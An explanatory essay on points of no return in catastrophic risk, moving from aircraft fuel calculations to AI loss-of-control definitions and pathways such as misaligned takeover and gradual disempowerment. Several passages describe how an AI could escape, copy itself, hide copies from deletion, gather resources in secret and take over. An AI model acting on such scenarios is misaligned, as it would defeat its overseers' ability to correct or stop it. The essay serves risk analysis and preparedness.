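# Points of no return in catastrophic risk: how independent pathways combine

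## What a point of no return is

A point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer regain control of a situation, whether or not any harm has appeared yet. The phrase comes from air navigation. *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, defines it as the point in a flight at which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to the airfield it left. Researchers who study catastrophic risk apply the idea to much larger possible losses, such as humanity permanently losing control over artificial intelligence (AI). The aircraft case is the simplest, since a navigator can calculate the point before take-off.

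### The aircraft case

Suppose an aircraft has fuel for E hours, flies out at a ground speed O and would fly home at a ground speed H. After T hours it is O × T miles from base, and the way back would take O × T / H hours. The crew can still turn round as long as the time out and the time back add up to no more than E. The last moment at which that holds is

T = E × H / (O + H)

If an aircraft has 10 hours of fuel and flies out against the wind at 400 knots (nautical miles per hour) and home with the wind at 500 knots, T is 10 × 500 / 900, or 5.56 hours. The aircraft is then 2,222 nautical miles from base, and the flight home would use up the remaining 4.44 hours of fuel. If the wind blew the other way, making the outward leg the faster one, the aircraft would reach the point of no return after only 4.44 hours. Code7700, a reference site for pilots, gives the formula as a distance, E × O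 × H / (O + H), which comes to 2,222 nautical miles in either wind.

At 5.56 hours, only the crew's options change. The engines run as before, nearly half the usable fuel remains, and a passenger looking out of the window would notice no difference.

The calculated point depends on the fuel reserve the navigator assumes, and it deliberately comes a little before the physical one. For E, SKYbrary uses "safe endurance", which leaves out the fuel that the aircraft should still have when it arrives back overhead. ANAC's *point of no return*, a glossary entry on the site of Brazil's civil aviation agency, likewise defines the point as the farthest distance from which an aircraft can return with a given safety margin of fuel. An aircraft a few minutes past the calculated point could therefore probably still reach home by burning its reserve.

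In catastrophic risk, a point of no return is the moment after which no intervention still available to people would restore their control, even if the harm comes later. The term has a weaker meaning in aviation, where an aircraft past its point of no return can no longer fly home but normally lands at its destination.

### Trigger, crossing and visible disaster

On 7 October 2013 a Royal New Zealand Air Force Boeing 757 left Christchurch for Pegasus Field in Antarctica with 117 passengers and 13 crew. It could not carry enough fuel for the round trip, and Antarctica had no other aerodrome where it could safely land. New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) later reconstructed the flight, which had two return points. The aircraft passed the first at 12:44. This point assumed that the cabin would lose pressure and the aircraft would have to fly home at low level, which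 burns more fuel. It passed the second, which assumed a normal return at high altitude, at 13:25.

A fog bank lay about five kilometres from the runway, and forecasters assured the crew that it would stay away. At 12:25 the weather service issued a special report of increasing cloud, but it never reached the aircraft. A similar report arrived at 12:57. The crew telephoned the forecasters, who said the fog was still more than five kilometres away and the sky over the field was clear. At 13:45, twenty minutes after the second return point, a new report came in that fog had formed over Pegasus Field.

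People often confuse three moments that were separate in this case. The triggering event starts the dangerous sequence. Here it was the turn in the weather, and there were signs of it an hour before the second return point. The crossing is the moment when the last adequate response stops being possible. Here it was 13:25, if returning home counts as that response. The visible disaster is the harm itself, which never came on this flight. The crew broke off a first approach at 410 feet without seeing the runway, circled for nearly two hours, broke off a second at 100 feet, and on the third saw the runway lights from about 110 feet. The tanks then held enough fuel for one more attempt. If the third approach had ended in a crash, the crash would have come more than three hours after the crossing.

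Two other details of the inquiry also apply to larger cases. TAIC found that the weather reports and forecasts given to the crew met the criteria for flying on, so the crew passed the return point while following the rules. It criticised the earlier risk assessment for not taking adequate account of how much worse bad weather would be for an aircraft with nowhere else to go. And about ten minutes after the Boeing's first attempt, a Canadian Twin Otter tried the same approach in the same fog and also failed to see the field. The Twin Otter had skis, so it could divert to Williams Field, 17 kilometres away, where it landed by sight. The Boeing had no such alternative, so nobody could have located the point of no return from the weather alone, without knowing each crew's options.

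The three moments can be far apart or, as in an explosion, nearly simultaneous. When the trigger comes years before the crossing, there is time to intervene, and anyone who mistakes the trigger for the crossing gives up too early. People who write about AI worry about the opposite mistake, which is waiting for visible harm before acting.

### The date that matters for AI takeover

An AI takeover, in the obvious sense, has happened once an AI or a group of AIs has firm political control of the world and a monopoly on violence. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that anyone making plans should care about an earlier date, the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He was writing about career advice, where a plan that takes many years to produce results is a bad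 one if the results come after that day. He thought that day could come years before the milestones forecasters usually watch for, such as world economic output doubling within four years or the deployment of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities as broad as a person's).

He gave three examples.

- A superhuman AGI that can pursue goals of its own is still in its "box", cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it, that is, to make its goals match what people want. Other developers will soon build and release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The only thing that could oppose an unaligned AGI would be another unaligned AGI. The conquest itself might take years, but the outcome is already settled.
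- Many weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and their capabilities improve much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or to keep AIs out of positions of power. People wish they had done the research, or built a political movement, while the opposition was weaker.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have ruined the ability of the relevant communities to reason together. Every subject has become so tribal that no hope remains of getting governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously. A variant is that the people worried about AI have themselves fallen apart or become worse at finding the truth.

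Only the first example includes a superhuman system, and that system has not yet escaped. By the point of no return, each example has lost something different: the time to convince other developers, the political opportunity to slow down, or a public able to weigh an argument. An observer watching for obvious signs, such as robots in the streets, would notice nothing wrong in any of the three.

Kokotajlo gave these examples as illustrations and attached no probabilities to them. They are not equally convincing as cases of something irreversible. Political majorities shift and public debate has recovered from bad periods, so the second and third examples need a further reason why recovery would come too late. The first already includes one. His definition is also looser than the strict one, because it requires only that a certain group of people lose most of its influence. He added that influence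 may not vanish on one day, and that a gradual loss over several years might already be under way. People disagree about whether "the point" is a real feature of events or a convenient simplification, but the practical argument holds either way, because effort achieves little once most of the influence has gone.

Kokotajlo credited the same thought to Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and quoted him from a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). When Ord estimated the chance that humanity fails to get through this century, he included cases such as delayed climate damage, in which people are past the point of no return although the effects are still to come. He said that one should attend to "the time of action" rather than the time of the event.

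Ord's clearest example was an asteroid on course for Earth. The critical date is the last one on which people could launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food to survive the aftermath. By Ord's definition, the catastrophe happens on that date, even if the asteroid is still far away and everyone is alive and well. The date depends on the available technology. Ord was surprised to learn that no known deflection method would work on an asteroid ten kilometres across, which has about a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre asteroid. For an asteroid that size, the critical date would currently be the last one on which people could start storing enough food or finding substitutes for it.

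### Existential catastrophe

Ord was putting a date on existential catastrophe, which he defined in another podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". By potential he means the value of the best futures humanity could still realistically reach. He pictures all the courses history might take as a huge cloud of trajectories. Extinction shrinks the cloud to a single future in which people make no more choices. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation leaves a few futures of little value.

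An existential catastrophe can happen even if humanity survives. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime controls the whole globe and holds people in extremely constrained lives. If there were never a way out, this would be an existential catastrophe even with a large and healthy population. The same is true of permanent disempowerment by AI, in which people go on living, perhaps in comfort, but can never regain the power to decide their own future. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate of AI risk is the chance that humanity loses control of its future in a negative way. He told the Future of Life Institute that he would count digital successors as rightful heirs if they could fulfil humanity's potential, so on his account a deliberate and well-judged handover would not be a catastrophe.

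Loss of control is a broader term that covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop a system, even if operators manage to shut it down a few days later. Such an episode may do serious damage without passing a point of no return.

### Pathways and probabilities

A pathway is a causal sequence that would be enough by itself to carry a system past the point of no return. Each of Kokotajlo's three examples outlines a pathway, since any one of them would be enough without the others.

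The probability of crossing a point of no return by some pathway means little without a stated period. Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all sources over a century; the same chance over the next ten years would be far more alarming. An estimate also depends on assumptions about how people will respond. Ord's one in six allows for the efforts he expects them to make, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure would be about one in three if humanity kept mostly ignoring the risks. He offered these numbers as subjective best guesses and did not expect the evidence in his book to compel readers to adopt them.

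A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. Ord put the chance of an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting Earth in an average century at about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers have plotted the paths of the known asteroids of this size and found none on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Given this information about the same asteroids, the chance for the coming century falls to roughly a hundredth of the average.

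Conditional probabilities also link the steps within a pathway. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Ord calculated his figure for AI this way. He gave about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of about 10%. People arguing about AI risk can easily misunderstand each other when one means the conditional figure and the other means the overall one.

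Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so P(B given A) equals P(B). An asteroid impact and a failure to align AI are nearly independent, since AI research does not affect asteroid orbits. Kokotajlo's second and third examples probably are not independent, because if persuasion tools wrecked public debate, it would also be harder to win a vote for slowing AI down.

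In the table of risk estimates that Wiblin discussed with Ord, the largest is one in ten, for unaligned AI. Engineered pandemics are at one in 30, nuclear war and climate change are at one in 1,000 each, and the other entries include a sizeable one for everything else. The chance that at least one of these goes wrong is one in six, or about 17%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The same can be true within a single hazard such as AI. People could lose control in more than one way, so the chance of passing the point of no return can be higher than the chance of doing so by the likeliest pathway.

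## What makes a loss of control irreversible

A loss of control is irreversible when nothing people could still do would end it. This depends on the state the system has reached, the interventions available, and what each intervention would lead to. Control engineers use the same three factors, and climate researchers have used them to calculate points of no return for global warming.

### The recoverable states

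A system's state is everything about it that affects what happens next. The state of the Boeing on its way to Antarctica included its position, its fuel and the wind. The state of an AI system that has escaped its operators' supervision would include how many copies are running, whose computers they are running on, which passwords they have, and whether anybody has noticed.

Viability theory, a branch of control theory, deals with how to hold a system within a set of desirable states. Its two main concepts appear in a paper by Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some choice of interventions keeps the system in the desirable region forever. The capture basin of a target is the set of states from which some choice of interventions brings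 the system to that target in finite time. If the desirable states are those in which people have control, these concepts give a definition of the threshold:

K = the states from which people can keep control indefinitely

R = the states from which some available course of action leads into K in finite time

Point of no return = the first moment at which the system is outside R

The recoverable set R consists of the safe set K and every state from which the available interventions can bring the system into K. A system that leaves R cannot come back. If an intervention could return it to R, further interventions could then bring it into K, so the state it started from would already belong to R. This argument holds only while the available interventions stay the same.

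Kittel and colleagues illustrate the regions with ducklings on a river. The ducklings are safe in the nest without effort and can hold their place in the calm water around it by swimming, but they cannot swim up a waterfall. The worst region is a "trench", from which the system can never return to the desirable region. In an "abyss", the system can reach the desirable region only a finite number of times, and it may be there now. People in an abyss could therefore still be directing an AI system after the point of no return, but they would have no way to keep that control.

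In a "lake", one of the other regions, people can stay in the desirable region as long as they keep managing the system, but they can reach lasting safety only by passing through the undesirable region first. In some lakes, the choice between staying and crossing is open only for a limited time. Shutting down an AI system that hospitals and power grids had come to depend on would be such a choice if their dependence grew every year.

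*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out that a system can be in a state where it can avoid immediate failure but will still fail within some finite time, so checking that the next step is safe does not show that a state is recoverable. In chess, for example, checkmate can be several moves away with no move that prevents it. The paper gives an algorithm for finding the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can avoid failure indefinitely. The algorithm starts with every state that has at least one action that does not cause immediate failure. It removes each action that leads to a state outside the set, then each state that has no actions left, and repeats both steps until there is nothing more to remove.

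An opponent shrinks the set of recoverable states. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of one method for calculating such sets, uses the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The controller steers one aircraft and has to allow for anything the other might do. A state is dangerous if it could lead to a collision despite the best possible control. If an AI system worked against its operators, a state would likewise be recoverable only if they had an intervention that would succeed against the system's best countermove.

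A system can cross a danger level and still be recoverable. In *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues distinguished a "tipping level" from a "point of no return". The tipping level is the amount of climate forcing (extra heating, for instance from greenhouse gases) that would bring about a specific consequence if it lasted long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence is inevitable even if people reduce the forcing. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, the forcing can exceed the tipping level for a time without making the consequence inevitable.

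### The timing condition

While the system is still inside R, people have to notice the trouble, decide what to do and do it. They can recover control only if

detection time + decision time + action time < time until the system leaves R

with both sides counted from the triggering event. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a fast response can still be the wrong one.

Take an invented case. At midnight a program escapes from a laboratory and begins copying itself onto other computers, and the number of copies doubles every hour. A response team, once it is at work, can delete 1,000 copies an hour. If there are n copies at the start of an hour, the number at its end is

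2n − 1,000

or zero, if that figure is negative. From 900 copies the count falls to 800, then 600, then 200, then zero. From 1,100 it rises to 1,200, 1,400 and 1,800. The recoverable set is every count below 1,000.

The program starts as a single copy at midnight and doubles every hour, so there are 512 copies at nine in the morning and 1,024 at ten. It leaves the recoverable set about two minutes before ten, when it passes 1,000 copies. Suppose the team needs five hours to notice, two to get permission and two to get its deletion tool running. The team then starts deleting at nine, when there are 512 copies, and has 24 left at ten and none at eleven. If permission takes three hours, the team starts at ten, when there are 1,024 copies. At eleven there are 1,048, and the team falls further behind every hour after that. Doubling the deletion capacity to 2,000 copies an hour would delay the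 deadline by only one hour.

Climate researchers have to allow for similar delays. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that includes two. Emissions start to fall some years after the moment for action, because technology, economies and institutions change slowly, and greenhouse gas concentrations start to fall some years after that. The paper defines the point of no return as the first year in which even the steepest reduction it considers, taking effect that year, would be too late. "Too late" can mean that the climate stays outside the safe region for longer than a set number of years, or that it is outside in 2100. The last useful decision therefore comes before the point of no return, by the sum of the two delays.

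Nobody has measured these times for AI, but some of the weak points are known. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that industry safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, people have to argue during an incident about whether it warrants an emergency response, which lengthens the decision time. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

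*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a "small window" in which a system is already strategically capable but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. It also discusses containment that keeps a situation from becoming irrecoverable, at least for a time, without ending the system's efforts to take over authority. Such containment increases the right-hand side of the condition. In the invented case, a firewall that stopped all copying for six hours would move the deadline from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m., even if it removed no copies.

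A slow process can also fail the condition. The same paper describes "slow capture", in which critical sectors come to depend on AI over years while people lose their skills and oversight decays. The window is then far longer than ten hours, but there may be no single event to detect. If society needed fifteen years to notice and respond, a ten-year window would be too short.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) discuss a related mismatch they call control lag, which occurs when developers make consequential changes to AI systems faster than people can assess and respond to them. They caution that lag alone does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone a release until the response is ready.

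### A threshold that depends on the means

In the invented case, the figure of 1,000 copies depends on the team as much as on the program. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post about AI takeover raised this dependence as an objection, saying that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. The commenter gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball without knowing how one would stop it. Suppose the only means is a net that holds objects with a momentum below X kilogram-metres per second. The ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so it becomes unstoppable X / 9.8 seconds after its release. That is two seconds for a net rated at 19.6 and four seconds for one rated at 39.2. The commenter argued that it would be odd to treat that moment as fixed in advance and use it to decide how strong a net to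 buy.

The commenter added that real influence over events is too complicated to have one identifiable turning point, and that a pessimist about AI should think most chances passed long ago, for example in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the alignment problem. Kokotajlo agreed with most of this, but replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we" and the influence that group has now, so chances lost in 1960 do not count.

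Whether a loss of control is irreversible depends on which means of recovery are counted, and engineers already write their definitions accordingly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), for instance, defines a "losing set" of states from which no sequence of actions from a given, finite list can keep the system safe indefinitely. The threshold still isn't arbitrary, because once those means are specified, physics determines when the system crosses it.

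The date is still useful for choosing a net, even though it depends on the means available, because a planner can calculate a date for each set of means and compare them. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) did this for global warming, calculating the latest year in which governments could begin cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C in 2100. That year was 2035 if the share of renewable energy rises by 2% a year, and 2045 if it rises by 5% a year. With the slower rise, removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century moved the date from 2035 to 2042. Requiring a 95% chance instead of 67% brought it forward to 2022. These figures are from 2018 and no longer describe the present, but they show how many years each of the means added.

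For AI, it is hard to list the actions still available to people. Another commenter observed that on the most generous reading there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody "could" always type out the source code of a safe AI. A useful list includes only actions that people know how to take and could organise in time. Careful people will disagree about which actions qualify, and much of the disagreement over whether a point of no return is near comes from this.

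### When political will returns

Political will is the hardest item to place on such a list because it can return after it is lost. A government that refuses to restrict AI this year may do so in three years, after an election, a wave of unemployment or one powerful leader changing their mind. If only political will is missing, its absence looks temporary, so "no return" seems the wrong term.

This is a good objection to treating the present lack of will as proof that the threshold has already been crossed. Anyone who claims that the loss of control is permanent has to name something that would keep the will from returning. For example, companies and their AI systems might have captured public institutions so thoroughly that nobody in them can still form an independent wish to govern. That claim needs its own evidence, which a run of lost votes does not provide.

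Will that does return may also return too late. Suppose that in any given year there is a 20% chance that governments recover the will to act, that each year's chance is independent of the others, and that they would succeed if they acted before a technical deadline. The chance that will returns within n years is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance of recovery is 67% with five years left before the deadline, 49% with three years left, and 20% with one year left. The politics in this example never gets worse, so the chance falls only because fewer years remain in which a change of mind would still help.

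### A recovery probability that falls over time

The recovery probability is the chance that people regain control from a given state with the means then available. It makes recoverability a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. In the invented case of the copying program, suppose the team might be able to delete 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 copies an hour and considers each figure equally likely. The team succeeds if it can delete more copies an hour than exist when it starts.

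| Team starts at | Copies | Recovery probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 128 | 100% |
| 8:00 | 256 | 80% |
| 9:00 | 512 | 60% |
| 10:00 | 1,024 | 40% |
| 11:00 | 2,048 | 20% |
| 12:00 | 4,096 | 0% |

The true point of no return falls sometime that morning, but the team cannot know when until it has tried its tool. It does know that each hour of delay after seven lowers its chance of success by 20 percentage points, and it can act on that without knowing whether that point comes at nine or at eleven.

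Van Zalinge and colleagues treat the climate in the same way. They use stochastic viability kernels to sort starting conditions by the probability that the climate stays in the safe region. In one run of a deliberately simple model, a climate that started at 288 kelvin (about 15 °C) with 400 parts per million of greenhouse gases, expressed as carbon dioxide, had a more than 90% probability of staying below 293 kelvin until 2200. The point of no return can be dated only after someone chooses the lowest acceptable probability of staying in the safe region.

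This answers part of each objection. It allows for the continuum of lost influence that one commenter expected, since a curve can slope down gradually without any turning point. It also includes the chance that political will returns in time, so nobody has to judge that it is permanently lost. But the probability still depends on the list of means, and a better net or a new treaty would raise the whole curve. A low probability also does not mean that the point of no return has been crossed. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date establishes that a collapse of civilisation is irreversible.

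### Competing definitions of loss of control

Only some definitions of loss of control include irreversibility. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found no consensus. They looked most closely at two that came out of large consultations. Under the definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, people who have lost control have no clear path to regaining it. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite the International AI Safety Report's 2026 edition for the idea of AI systems operating outside human control.

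An early stage of trouble can therefore count as a loss of control under one definition but not under another. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An escape that operators end within a day could meet that definition, but not one that requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

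Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, ordered by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but stay below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction.

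The scheme usefully treats persistence as a separate dimension, but two of its choices limit its use for finding a point of no return. The researchers plotted twelve scenarios from the literature using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so the plot cannot distinguish an expensive accident that ends in a week from a cheap one that never ends. They also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. A comfortable population that can never again decide its own future would be past the point of no return, yet it fits none of the scheme's three degrees.

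Chin and colleagues argue that writers on loss of control rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Power over things is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry. To be in control, a person or group must be able to choose goals and change them. It also needs a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose own goals fit the main goal.

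The loop has the same stages as the timing condition, and Chin and colleagues list ways each stage can fail: indicators can lag behind events, decision-makers can be unable to decide, and actions can come at the wrong time. They also distinguish who has control and at what level. A company can lose control of one product while its government keeps control of the industry. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI causes enough disruption to the things they depend on.

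This definition is broad enough to include ordinary failures. The researchers accept this and write that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Their definition helps identify which part of a system of control has broken, but determining whether the break is permanent still requires the recoverable set. Other writers sort cases by how control is lost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys this literature, takes from Bengio a distinction between active loss, where the AI system undermines human control, and passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Either kind can be temporary or permanent.

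### What a contained incident can show

In the invented case, the team starts at nine and has deleted every copy by eleven, so the situation was still recoverable at nine with the means the team had. Responding within nine hours would not always be fast enough. If the copies had doubled every half hour, the program would have left the recoverable set before five in the morning, more than four hours before the team started.

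The invented program also does nothing except copy itself. A program that prepared for deletion, for example by hiding some of its copies, would be harder to stop. One success is also weak evidence about the probability of recovery. If the chance of containing such an incident were only 50%, a first incident would still be contained half the time. Incidents that people can investigate afterwards are also a biased sample, because after an irreversible loss of control there might be nobody able to publish a report.

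### Catastrophe, recovery and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki put recovery into a formula for existential risk from AI. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about. Let E be the event that at least one of three permanent outcomes occurs: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

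P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term applies the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities, so it does not assume independence. The second term covers permanent losses that occur without such a catastrophe. The formula is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates for its terms.

Q is somewhat wider than a recovery probability. It includes cases where people regain what they lost and cases where they never lost it, for instance because enough institutions kept working throughout. Survivors who rebuilt their cities but stayed permanently disempowered would count as a failure. Multiplying the separate chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes does not give Q, because the outcomes can overlap and share causes.

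As an invented example, suppose the probability of catastrophe, P(C), is 10%, Q is 80%, and the probability of permanent loss without catastrophe is 3%. The first term is 10% × 20%, or 2%, and the total is 5%. Suppose a new safeguard then prevents most of the milder catastrophes, so that P(C) falls to 4%. The remaining catastrophes are on average harder to survive, so Q drops to 60%. The first term has fallen from 2% to 1.6%, but someone watching only Q would think the world had become more dangerous. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing the joint terms.

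The second term, which includes gradual disempowerment, is easy to forget because people tend to picture a disaster that they either recover from or don't. In gradual disempowerment, institutions hand over one decision after another, each for a sensible reason, until people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Leaving the term out amounts to assuming that its probability is zero. In the first set of numbers, perfect preparation for disasters would raise Q to 100% and remove the 2%, but the other 3% would remain.

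## The pathways by which control over AI could be lost

Researchers have not agreed on a list of the ways people could permanently lose control over AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic AI risk and found their categories fairly subjective. One lists misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, while another lists malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Four pathways cover much of the discussion: takeover by misaligned AI systems, gradual disempowerment, seizure of lasting power by a human group, and competitive or careless deployment that removes the means of correction.

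### Sotala's disjunctive argument

Kaj Sotala, then writing for the Foundational Research Institute, argued in a blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several pathways could be enough for disaster. He was answering a common objection that the standard story needs a long chain of events. Critics say an AI would have to escape from its developers, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do this before anyone notices, so humanity is safe if any link fails. Sotala developed his argument in a 2018 paper and summarised its main ideas in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. In his view, people who want to stay in control have to deal with every pathway, since blocking one leaves the others open.

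The 2016 post lists four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In a hardware overhang, computers are already powerful enough to run thousands or millions of AIs when somebody finds the algorithm for general intelligence. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware, run on it, and so finish the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still. The fourth way is a gradual shift of power, as firms automate one task after another to save money. Sotala stressed that the four are not mutually exclusive. For example, a hardware overhang could contribute to a speed explosion.

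The 2018 analysis varies several other features of the story.

- The size of the AI's advantage. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. Sotala added the major strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a global catastrophe with ten million deaths or more.
- How the AI gains autonomy. It may escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. Its owners may release it for profit, for criminal or ethical reasons, out of desperation, or because they trust it. It may also stay formally confined while making the decisions in practice, as when a company's AI adviser has never been wrong and no manager will risk their job by overruling it.
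- The number of AIs. If there are several, each may do better by acting early on a poor chance than by waiting while a rival gets ahead.

Sotala also argued that an AI would need only the "crucial capabilities" for a takeover, not superintelligence in every field. He focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare.

Many of these alternatives are different ways of completing the same step. Whether an AI escapes or its owners release it, it still needs goals that conflict with people's goals and enough capability to act on them. If developers could reliably prevent such goals, neither route would lead to a loss of control. So the critics are partly right that several steps must all occur, but some of those steps are more likely than they look because each can happen in several ways.

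### Takeover by misaligned systems

This pathway starts with one or more AI systems that can plan and act on their own and whose goals conflict with what people want. The usual explanation of how this could happen rests on two theses of Bostrom's, which *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) summarises. The first is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The second is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. One of the paper's examples goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. An AI with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, endangers humanity without any hostility by taking over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the proof.

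In the version Sotala calls the classic takeover, an AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, improves itself rapidly, escapes to the internet, gathers influence and resources in secret, and then strikes. The point of no return comes during the secret phase, before the strike makes the disaster visible. It is the point at which people's best response, such as shutting down data centres or freezing accounts, would fail against the AI's best countermove.

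Just before the point of no return, the AI system still depends on computers, money and human helpers that its opponents could take away. The people who run the computers might be able to act within hours, without waiting for a law or a treaty, but they would need evidence that the system was working against them. A weaker system's failed attempt to take control could provide some of that evidence. Sotala's reasoning about rival AIs makes such early attempts plausible, though he warned that an AI that acted too soon might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

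The starting condition is the easiest part to doubt. AI Impacts, a project that collects arguments and evidence about the future of AI, lists several objections. It is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans, or whether greater competence eventually beats every other form of power. The argument also seems to apply to groups such as corporations, so its proponents must explain why corporations are not an existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. Cappelen and Goldstein's *AI Survival Stories* reduces the case for catastrophe to two premises, and the argument fails if either is false. The premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity.

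A fairly good answer to the objection about corporations is that they consist of people and sell mostly to people. The objection about goals is harder to settle because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a pathway that starts when machines become more competitive than people in almost all the roles society needs people for. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities or an AI that seeks power.

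The economy, culture and the state currently serve human interests fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. The systems also depend on people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This implicit dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

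Adoption comes first, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, and investors prefer workers that can be copied. Training people for jobs that machines may soon do looks wasteful, so human skills can decline even before the machines arrive. Next, income shifts from wages to the owners of AI, and ordinary consumers count for less in the market. A government funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. In culture, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and ideas can spread among AIs even if they harm the people who hold them.

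These changes reinforce one another. Companies use their growing wealth to win political and public support for more automation, which makes them richer still. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, citizens can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the state for that income, and the state no longer needs their labor or taxes.

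Kulveit and colleagues leave the question of where the threshold lies to further research. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be prosperous but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Humanity could cross the threshold during relative disempowerment, while living standards are still rising. Sienicki and Sienicki note that delegation is not a permanent loss as long as people keep effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By this standard, the point of no return comes when people have too little of these three left to rebuild what they have lost.

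Shortly before then, a government that still answered to voters could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, or tax AI revenue to fund human participation in key sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits reduce economic value, so firms have a reason to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others.

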